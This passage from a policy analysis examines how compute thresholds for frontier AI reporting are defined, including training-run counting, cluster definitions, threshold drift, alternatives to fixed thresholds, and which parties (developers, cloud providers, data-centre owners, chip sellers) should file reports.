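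They turn this into a general test. A computation counts if it directly updates the parameters of the final model, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Abandoned experiments do not count. The developer also does not have to itemise techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks. That exemption saves paperwork, but it can make a run that has passed a threshold appear to be below it. If a developer counts 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and omits another 2 × 10²⁵, the omitted part is only 18 per cent of the true total, but the run has passed 10²⁶.

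Definitions differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues exclude it because a developer can reuse such data for any model, just as it can reuse text written by people. A recital in the preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission's guidelines follow the recital. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which does not obviously cover generating data for a model to learn from later.

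There was another loose end in the American text. The EU counts the "cumulative" compute behind a model, whereas Commerce applied its threshold to "any AI model training run" and never said whether to add successive stages together. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data with an older model. The same project then has three possible sizes:

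| Definition | What goes into the count | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, if each stage is a separate run | Pre-training, as the largest stage | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Commerce, if the stages form one run; also Erben and colleagues | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act | Pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

Only the European counting method puts this project above 10²⁶ operations. A new rule with that threshold should therefore require developers to add up the compute from every training stage, however long the pauses between stages. Otherwise a developer could avoid reporting by calling each stage a separate run.

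Distillation raises the question of how far back the count should go. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. For example, training a teacher with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer then uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to run the teacher over 10 trillion tokens and produce targets for the student, and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a student of 100 billion parameters on them. Under the method of Erben and colleagues, the student's total is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the compute used to produce the targets. It excludes the teacher's own training because nobody knows how to determine what share of that training ended up in the student.

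This gap is smaller if the law requires a notice for every large run, because the developer would already have had to report the teacher model. It is serious if developers must report only when they put a model on the market, because they could then keep the teacher in-house and sell only the student.

The compute used to train a model may also be divided between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but neither company carried out a run of that size, and the second may not know how much compute the first used.

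Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If it cannot find the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a model that was already covered.

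The second company in the example meets neither test. In Europe, the original model would be far above the reporting threshold, so the Commission should at least know about that model. Under a 10²⁶ threshold that applies to each company's run separately, no one would have to report the finished model.

### Which models the thresholds catch

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It gave compute figures for 25 of them, only two of which were above 10²⁶. The European threshold thus covered much of the industry's recent output, and the American one only a handful of runs.

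| Model | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | No |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Yes |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision | Yes |

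Few of these estimates are precise enough to settle a legal dispute. Epoch rated nine of them as high precision. When a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, the plausible range was 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which spans the American threshold. Epoch gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o3 because inferring compute from test scores doesn't suit reasoning models. It also listed 22 models that it thought fell below 10²⁵, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

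Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 depend heavily on the method. The figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes from test scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, that gives a range of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI would have had to report the run under the American proposal if the hardware estimate is right, but not if the estimate from test scores is. Epoch wrote that it had better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP, so the hardware estimate probably deserves more weight.

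OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it was a clear improvement on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below 10²⁶. This estimate is rough, but Epoch AI also argued on other grounds that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model because it lacked the time and training material to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale while competitors were gaining on it.

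If these estimates are right, a 10²⁶ threshold would have required OpenAI to report GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, its stronger model. The government might still have learned of GPT-5 indirectly, because a company that reported GPT-4.5 would have had to answer follow-up questions about any other dual-use foundation models it was training or planning. But an official would have had to ask the right question, and a developer whose only large run was comparable to GPT-5's would have received no questions.

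xAI took the opposite approach. Epoch's estimates for both Grok 3 and its successor, Grok 4, are above 10²⁶. Epoch puts the training cost of Grok 4 at about $500 million, which would buy roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the price that Heim and Koessler assumed. The American threshold would therefore have caught Grok 4 and missed GPT-5, although both were leading models released within weeks of each other.

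The comparison can't be extended to 2026 because Epoch's list of large models has no compute estimate for any model released that year. The missing estimates include those for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of capabilities in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The public therefore can't tell whether the best models of 2026 came from runs above 10²⁶. Mandatory reports would provide that information directly, which is one of the better arguments for requiring them.

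### Why a fixed threshold drifts

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to one year's largest run would be about a hundredth of the largest run three years later.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that, if past trends in investment and hardware continue, developers will have released about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, has about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while its most expansive scenario has 80 and 528. These totals count each model once, however many versions the developer later makes of it, so a regulator could receive more filings than the totals suggest. For the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates up to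 August 2026 were highly uncertain, ranging from 25 models to about 2,000.

The largest training runs may grow more slowly because training competes with other uses for the same chips. Josh You of Epoch said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips to the run for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments, which Josh You thought would have been "pretty irresponsible".

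Better algorithms, by contrast, let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a model that once required a reportable run can later come from an unreportable one. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, matching its performance a year later would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at Ho's central rate (1.9 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ across the plausible range) and 2.5 × 10²⁵ at Amodei's.

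*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain from algorithmic progress appears only in large models, so small developers may have benefited far less than these average rates suggest. Most researchers cannot afford the frontier-scale experiments that could settle this.

The shift towards reinforcement learning produced a jump on top of this gradual improvement. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later stages could get the same overall performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer kind of reinforcement learning. That cuts total compute by a factor of about nine, so a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the American threshold, would shrink to about 2.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch stresses that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and varies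 between tests.

Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. Compute for this kind of reinforcement learning was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that pace it would soon make up a large part of any training budget, and total compute would then have to rise again. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Without an estimate of GPT-6's training compute, nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction.

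Whether a government should raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to cover every model with a given capability would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which would also bring in a growing number of ordinary models. If it wants to cover only the leading developers, it would have to raise the threshold as their training runs grow. Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold, first to 10²⁶, and review it twice a year. By Epoch's estimate, that first increase would have excluded GPT-5 unless the Commission had learned of the model some other way and designated it.

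### Hooker's critique and the alternatives

The best-known critique of these rules is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can greatly improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to answer. She also finds that governments never properly justified the numbers they chose. If governments use thresholds at all, she recommends updating them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

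Some evidence in the study by Erben and colleagues supports her. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on a standard test of school mathematics. Researchers then raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent with about 2 per cent more training compute. But Erben and colleagues add that such small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones across many subjects, so a high score on one test doesn't mean they are as capable.

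Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Pistillo and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, treat the threshold only as a first filter and want governments to keep updating it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and says lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The defenders' strongest practical point is still timing, since neither test results nor user numbers exist before training.

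Hooker's argument about risk matters less for a rule that is only meant to find frontier runs, because a small but dangerous model would not come from a frontier run. Her argument about fixed numbers is a stronger objection, because such a rule assumes that the most capable models come from the largest runs, and in 2025 GPT-5 probably did not come from one. Compute still separates models like GPT-5 from the vast majority of others. The mistake was to rely so heavily on a single round number near the top of the compute range.

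One way to adapt the threshold is to define it relative to the leading models. Erben and colleagues want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also consider setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, based on Grok 3. Six models with compute figures on Epoch's list exceed that level, and GPT-5 would have exceeded it too, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 would no longer have been covered.

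A relative threshold has its own problems. A developer about to start training can't know whether its run will rank twelfth or twenty-fifth, and the regulator can't rank unreported runs. If the threshold follows the largest known run, a company could also exempt its smaller runs from reporting by announcing one enormous run. A regulator can avoid most of these problems by converting the ranking into a fixed compute threshold for each six-month period and publishing a forecast for the next. To rank runs, it would need short notices from a wider group of developers, perhaps all those with runs above a third of the main threshold.

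Another alternative is to regulate developers according to features such as their total spending on AI research and development. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), because models and training methods change faster than the companies behind them. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch's estimate, while its flagship training run probably got smaller. A spending test would easily have kept OpenAI covered, and it would have reflected the many experiments behind GPT-5, which a count of the final run's compute leaves out.

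Spending alone doesn't identify a training run, however. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but that money also paid for answering customers' requests. A spending test can also miss an efficient newcomer, or a developer that gets its chips free from a parent company or a government. It works better alongside a compute threshold. A rule could require companies above a certain level of spending to report every run above, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, and all other developers to report only runs above a higher threshold. OpenAI would then have had to report GPT-5, but a small company using the same amount of compute to train a model would not.

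## Defining a reportable cluster

Tests based on spending or training compute identify developers, but not the places where a frontier run could happen. To list those places, a rule has to define a cluster. The only detailed official definition, in the 2024 US proposal, does not specify which kind of arithmetic to use when measuring a cluster's speed. That choice can change the number of chips needed to reach the threshold by a factor of two or more.

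### The 2024 definition, piece by piece

The proposal in the Federal Register covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" (billion bits per second). It applies only if their combined theoretical maximum is above 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity".

The networking condition separates a cluster from a collection of computers. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so they need fast links. A million high-end gaming PCs would in theory exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, but home broadband is too slow to train a frontier model on them in the usual way. "Transitively" means that indirect connections count, so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.

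The 2023 executive order set the network speed threshold at 100 Gbit/s and required the machines to be in a single data centre. BIS raised the threshold, presumably to exclude ordinary cloud servers, and dropped the single-site requirement.

The proposal does not say whether 300 Gbit/s applies to each cable or to all of a machine's cables together. Servers with Nvidia's older A100 chips often have eight 200 Gbit/s cables, for a total of 1,600 Gbit/s. An owner could argue that these machines do not form a cluster because no single cable exceeds 300 Gbit/s. The owner could make the same argument about two halls full of chips joined by hundreds of 200 Gbit/s cables. A new rule should count the total bandwidth.

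The "theoretical maximum" is the number of chips multiplied by the top speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. An inspector can check both against invoices and published specifications. The figure doesn't depend on utilisation, so an owner can't avoid reporting by claiming to use the chips inefficiently.

"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speed that some chips reach by skipping part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Makers advertise this higher speed. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia normally lists it on its data sheets, and it is double the speed that applies to most uses. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the data sheet gives 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the figure without sparsity is 1.979 × 10¹⁵. If the advertised figure counted, about 25,000 H100s would reach the threshold instead of about 50,500.

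The words "for AI training" presumably exclude speeds that a chip reaches only in work unsuited to training, and this part of the definition is hard to apply.

### The number format decides who must file

A chip works faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits. The proposal covers integer and floating-point operations but does not specify how many bits each number should have. The table shows how many H100s or B300s (a newer chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation) it takes to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, based on Nvidia's ratings without sparsity.

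| Number format | H100 chips needed | B300 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 101,000 | About 40,000 |
| 8-bit | About 50,500 | About 20,000 |
| 4-bit | Not supported | About 7,000 |

Other Blackwell chips are slower than the B300 in 4-bit arithmetic, and it takes up to about 11,000 of them to reach the threshold.

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 30,000 B300s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the cluster's top speed is 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is too low to require a report. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same cluster reaches 1.5 × 10²⁰, and the company has to report it.

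Each new generation of chips reduces the number needed to reach the threshold. Projections for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* imply that one of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, is equivalent to nearly nine H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rate, fewer than 6,000 Rubin chips would reach the threshold.

For 2026, a cluster's maximum speed "for AI training" is probably best read as its 8-bit speed. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, and that 4-bit formats are more likely when a model is answering users. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 16-bit arithmetic, and a company that still trains this way could honestly report the 16-bit speed as its maximum. Two owners of identical clusters could then reach different conclusions about whether to file.

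The simplest remedy is to name one format in the rule. Another is to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, as BIS does in its export controls on chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100 a total processing performance of about 15,800 on this basis. The H100's score is almost the same in 8-bit (1,979 trillion operations per second times 8) and 16-bit (989 trillion times 16). The B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so its 4-bit score is 50 per cent higher. The rule would still have to specify which score counts, but an owner could no longer halve its cluster's reported speed by choosing 16-bit.

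### What a cluster at the threshold can do

At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold completes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations each second. It therefore reaches 10²⁶, the US threshold for a training run, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The time for any other cluster follows in proportion:

days to reach 10²⁶ operations ≈ 29 × (10²⁰ ÷ the cluster's top speed)

A cluster at half the threshold speed, like Company B's in the first section, takes 58 days to complete the smallest reportable run, and one at a quarter of the threshold speed takes 116 days. Since full training runs can last six months, a cluster of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second can complete a reportable run. That is around 8,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or less than a sixth of the cluster threshold.

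GPT-4.5's training run may well have fallen into this gap. Even 100,000 H100s, the top of Epoch AI's range for that run, fall just short of the cluster threshold if performance is measured in 16-bit arithmetic. By that measure, OpenAI would probably have had to report the run even though nobody would have had to report the cluster.

A government that wants the cluster list to cover every place where a reportable run could happen should work backwards from the run:

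cluster threshold = run threshold ÷ (utilisation × longest plausible running time)

Assuming 40 per cent utilisation over six months, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Many more owners would have to file at that level, including some with no connection to frontier training. The higher threshold is defensible if the aim is only to know about the largest installations, which can carry out a frontier run quickly.

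Those installations far exceed the threshold. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was about as fast as 1.475 million H100s in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI. In 8-bit arithmetic that is 29 times the threshold, and at 40 per cent utilisation it would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a day. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an analysis of past growth, projects that the leading machine in 2030 will have two million chips and a speed of 2 × 10²² operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the same utilisation, that machine would complete 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half hours.

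### How many sites exceed the threshold

Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's chips in 8-bit arithmetic. Its June 2026 table lists 39 sites with chips in operation. Of these, 34 exceeded the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic and 25 in 16-bit arithmetic, assuming that their chips run half as fast in 16-bit. The choice of format therefore determines whether nine sites, five of them Google's, exceed the threshold.

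The table names nine companies as owners of 32 of the 34 sites and gives no owner for the other two. BIS had expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, so the number of owners was still manageable two years later. The number of sites had become large, however, so a few companies would have had a lot to report.

The true number of sites is probably higher. Epoch AI was tracking 99 by the end of November, some of them still under construction. It estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database also concentrates on large sites in the United States.

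The count is less certain near the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and converting power into computing speed can add error. Eight of the 39 sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the 8-bit threshold, four above it and four below.

On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its figure for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, barely above the 8-bit threshold, after revising its estimate of the mix of chips. It now lists about 173,000 chips of four kinds there, roughly half of them H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A report that gave only the total number of chips would make Wuhu look like one of the larger sites in the world, so owners should have to list how many chips of each type they have.

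### Where one cluster ends and another begins

Each of Epoch AI's sites is a group of buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart. Epoch AI notes that the buildings "may or may not be networked together". A site above the threshold could contain several clusters that each fall below it, or be part of a larger cluster that extends to other towns.

*Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, says developers increasingly want to train across several buildings and campuses, and gives Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as examples. In Epoch AI's June table, Google's Omaha site had about 140,000 H100-equivalents, Papillion 80,000 and Council Bluffs 160,000. Papillion alone falls below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. If Google has connected the three sites with fast enough fibre, Papillion is part of a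 cluster almost four times the threshold.

The proposal does not define "data center networking", so it is unclear whether fibre between campuses counts. If it does, a large cloud company's sites across the country might all form one cluster, because long-distance fibre can carry more than 300 Gbit/s. The company could then report a single total that revealed little about where the chips were. If fibre between campuses doesn't count, an owner could install chips capable of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at each of three campuses and train one model across all three without having to report any of them.

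A better rule would count connected sites together to determine whether the owner must file, then require a separate entry for each site. The owner would also list the fast links between sites and say whether it had run, or planned to run, a single training job across multiple sites.

### Clusters that grow

Large data centres open in stages. Over four days around the end of October 2026, Epoch AI raised its figure for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from 509,000 H100-equivalents to 1,019,000 as more buildings came into operation. Its figure for Lake Mariner, a site Anthropic uses, rose from 59,000 to 293,000 in a single step. That increase took Lake Mariner from well below the threshold to nearly three times the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, although the site was already above it in 8-bit arithmetic.

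Under the 2024 proposal, an owner would have had to report "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster, including plans for the next six months. That wording works well for a new site, but it is less clear whether an owner would have had to report chips added to an already reported cluster, or a cluster finished before the rule took effect. The proposal's explanatory section mentions additions and changes, and companies that "have developed" clusters, but the operative text does not.

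Growth after the first report matters because the largest sites grow quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would be more than three times the capacity listed in a year-old report on the previous record holder. A rule could instead apply to anyone who owns or operates a cluster above the threshold, and require a new report whenever the cluster's capacity has grown by, say, a quarter.

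### Rented chips and shared buildings

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, so the owner of a frontier cluster is often not its user. Oracle owns the chips in Abilene that OpenAI uses. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Colossus 2 has three users.

A company that rents a whole site for several years has arguably come "into possession" of a cluster, but a customer that rents chips by the hour probably hasn't. Three customers might also each rent a third of a cluster with a top speed of 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so that the cluster exceeds the threshold but no customer's share does. The threshold should apply to the whole cluster, however many customers share it, and the report should list anyone entitled to use a large part of it. Otherwise a government might miss the cluster, or count the same chips once for the owner and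 again for each tenant.

Shared buildings cause the opposite problem. Suppose two companies each install 30,000 H100s in a building owned by a third. If no fast connection links the two sets of machines, each is a separate cluster below the threshold, and neither company has to report. If the companies connect them, the combined cluster reaches about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but each company can say that it possesses only half the cluster. The proposal has no rule for adding the two halves.

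A company could exploit the same gap by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the proposal covered US companies' foreign branches but did not mention subsidiaries, which suggested that it left them out. A new rule should add up all connected chips under common control, and all chips that different owners have connected for joint use.

Outsiders often can't tell who owns or uses the chips at a site. Epoch AI can estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment and permits, but it may not know who uses the site because rental deals are often secret. It recently changed the listed owner of the chips at one site in Ulanqab, China, from VNET, a data-centre company, to "ByteDance (speculative)". Reports that named owners and main users would therefore give a government new information, even about sites visible in satellite images.

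### Why capacity does not reveal use

Developers can use a cluster's chips to train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next, or divide the chips between the two. They also use the chips to run experiments, generate training data, and train models they never release.

The best data on this division are for OpenAI. Epoch AI combined press reports on the company's spending with its own estimates of what the released models cost to train. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. Those runs accounted for about 7 per cent of this compute spending, other research and development for 66 per cent, and serving customers for 26 per cent.

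The division is approximate. The spending figures came from documents prepared for investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years, and the total probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The pattern is similar at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's research and development compute spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. They caution that these are shares of money. Final runs probably account for a higher share of operations, because experiments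 tend to use chips less efficiently.

Serving customers has since taken a larger share of compute at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. Anthropic still spent most of its 2025 compute on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A regulator therefore can't assume that one company's split applies to another company or stays the same from year to year.

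A drop in the share of chips used for final runs would not mean that large runs had stopped, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of its research and development compute, they would have used about 5 per cent of the total, or 87,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days while the other 95 per cent did other work.

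## Choosing who reports, and when

A list of clusters shows where a frontier run could take place, but a cluster's owner often can't tell whether a tenant is carrying one out, though the developer can. A reporting rule therefore has to specify who reports what, and at what stage of a run.

### Four possible filers

The developer, the cloud provider, the owner of the data centre and the seller of the chips each hold part of the information.

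| Filer | What it knows | What it can't see | Reasons for and against honest reporting | Gap it helps close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Planned compute, dates and purpose of the run | Other developers' runs | False reports bring penalties, but true ones can trigger safety duties and expose plans | The size and start of each run |
| Cloud provider | Who pays, for which chips and for how many hours | Customers' code and data, and what they rent elsewhere | No safety duties for the model, but a large customer to lose | Developers that rent chips and don't file |
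| Data-centre owner | Its tenants and their power use | Often the chips, and usually the work they do | Little stake in the run, but a duty of secrecy to the tenant | Clusters whose owners don't file |
| Chip seller | The first buyer, and the type and number of chips | Resale, later moves and use | Keeps sales records anyway, but may fear losing sales | Buyers that train on their own unreported chips |

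Any sensible rule must require the developer to file, because only the developer knows that three months of chip use will be a single run. The developer also has the most to gain from not reporting. Reports from the other three parties are mainly useful for finding developers that failed to file. Experience with taxes and banking suggests that third-party reports are more reliable than self-reports.

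The cloud provider can add the most information. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that every provider has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its chips. They think providers could probably use these to tell large-scale training from inference and estimate the compute used. But a provider can't check what data a model learns from, or whether the developer has tested it, without looking at the customer's code or data.

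Even the provider's estimate of compute is rough. If a customer has used 50 million hours on H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.4 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit, so the provider has to ask which format the customer used. The hours also include experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a customer's total compute could be two to four times what the training itself used. The provider can report that a customer has rented enough compute for a frontier run, but the developer has to supply the size of the run.

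A provider that reported its customers would probably lose some of them if its competitors didn't report theirs, so the duty has to apply to all providers. Some providers are also close partners of the developers they serve, as Microsoft is of OpenAI.

Heim and colleagues suggest that, before training begins, the provider could refuse access to a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government. A developer could then no longer avoid reporting just by staying silent, and would have to mislead the provider about its plans or divide the work.

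A developer could split a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP between two providers, using 7 × 10²⁵ for pre-training at one and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning at the other, and neither would see a customer above 10²⁶. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, but warn that US competition law may restrict this. They mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

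A simpler solution is for every provider to report customers that use more than, say, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and for the regulator to add up each customer's use across providers. A developer would then need at least four providers to reach 10²⁶ FLOP without being reported. It could still open accounts through shell companies, so providers would have to find out who controls each customer.

### When the developer owns the cloud

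Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can train models on their own chips. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape a provider's duties by calling its use of compute internal. Egan and Heim expected the US government would probably need additional legal authority to cover in-house computing.

Covering these companies would still not give the regulator two independent reports. If Google's managers decided to hide a run, they could tell both the AI laboratory and the data-centre division to leave it out. The duty would still help a little, because the data-centre division would have to keep the same records for internal jobs as for outside customers, and a named executive would have to sign its report. More employees would then know about a false filing, and one of them might speak up.

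When a company has no separate cloud provider, an independent account of its computing has to come from another outside source. The chip seller can supply one for purchased chips. Google designs many of its own chips, so the nearest outside record is the manufacturer's. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuing, anonymised reports on how the chips are used. These reports would be most valuable where there is no cloud provider to report.

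### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

A know-your-customer rule obliges a business to establish who its customers are. Banks already work under such rules, and Egan and Heim adapted them for AI computing in these steps:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, initially at about the compute used to train leading models such as GPT-4.
2. Before a customer passes the threshold, the provider verifies the company's identity and that of its "beneficial owners", the people who control it or own at least 25 per cent. It also asks what the compute is for.
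3. The provider counts chip-hours and sets warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.
4. The provider reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. The profile could include companies under sanctions, companies with unclear funding, and requests for far more compute than leading models normally need.

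If Company B from the first section rented its cluster, the warnings for a 10²⁶ threshold would come on about days 29 and 46. The provider would have 12 days after the second warning to finish its checks. It would usually know much sooner, since customers negotiate such large orders in advance.

Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. That is plausible for ordinary businesses, but most of Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for large models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Under an American-style threshold, many of the most important customers would therefore be borderline cases.

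The larger limitation is in the fourth step. A well-known American developer with clear funding might exceed the threshold without matching the high-risk profile. The provider would have a record of this, but the government would have to ask for it. The government would get a complete list of frontier developers that rent chips only if providers had to report every customer above the threshold.

The US government proposed something close to this for foreign customers only. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) combined requirements from two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, called for identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The second, Executive Order 14110, added reports on foreign customers that train large AI models.

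Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from all customers, and verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. They would also have had to report any transaction they knew could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. A provider would have counted as knowing this if it was aware that it was highly probable, or if it deliberately avoided finding out. A provider that failed to report could have faced civil or criminal penalties.

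The report would have had to identify the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations and expected start and completion dates. BIS asked the public what else the report should include, and left the technical definition of a reportable model for later. American providers would have had to make foreign resellers of their services check customers too, but the proposal did not count an American provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers.

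Together with the quarterly rule that BIS proposed that September, this proposal would have covered American developers directly and many foreign ones through their cloud providers. Neither proposal would have required a provider to report an American customer, even one that had failed to file its own report. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommended extending the provider's role to domestic customers.

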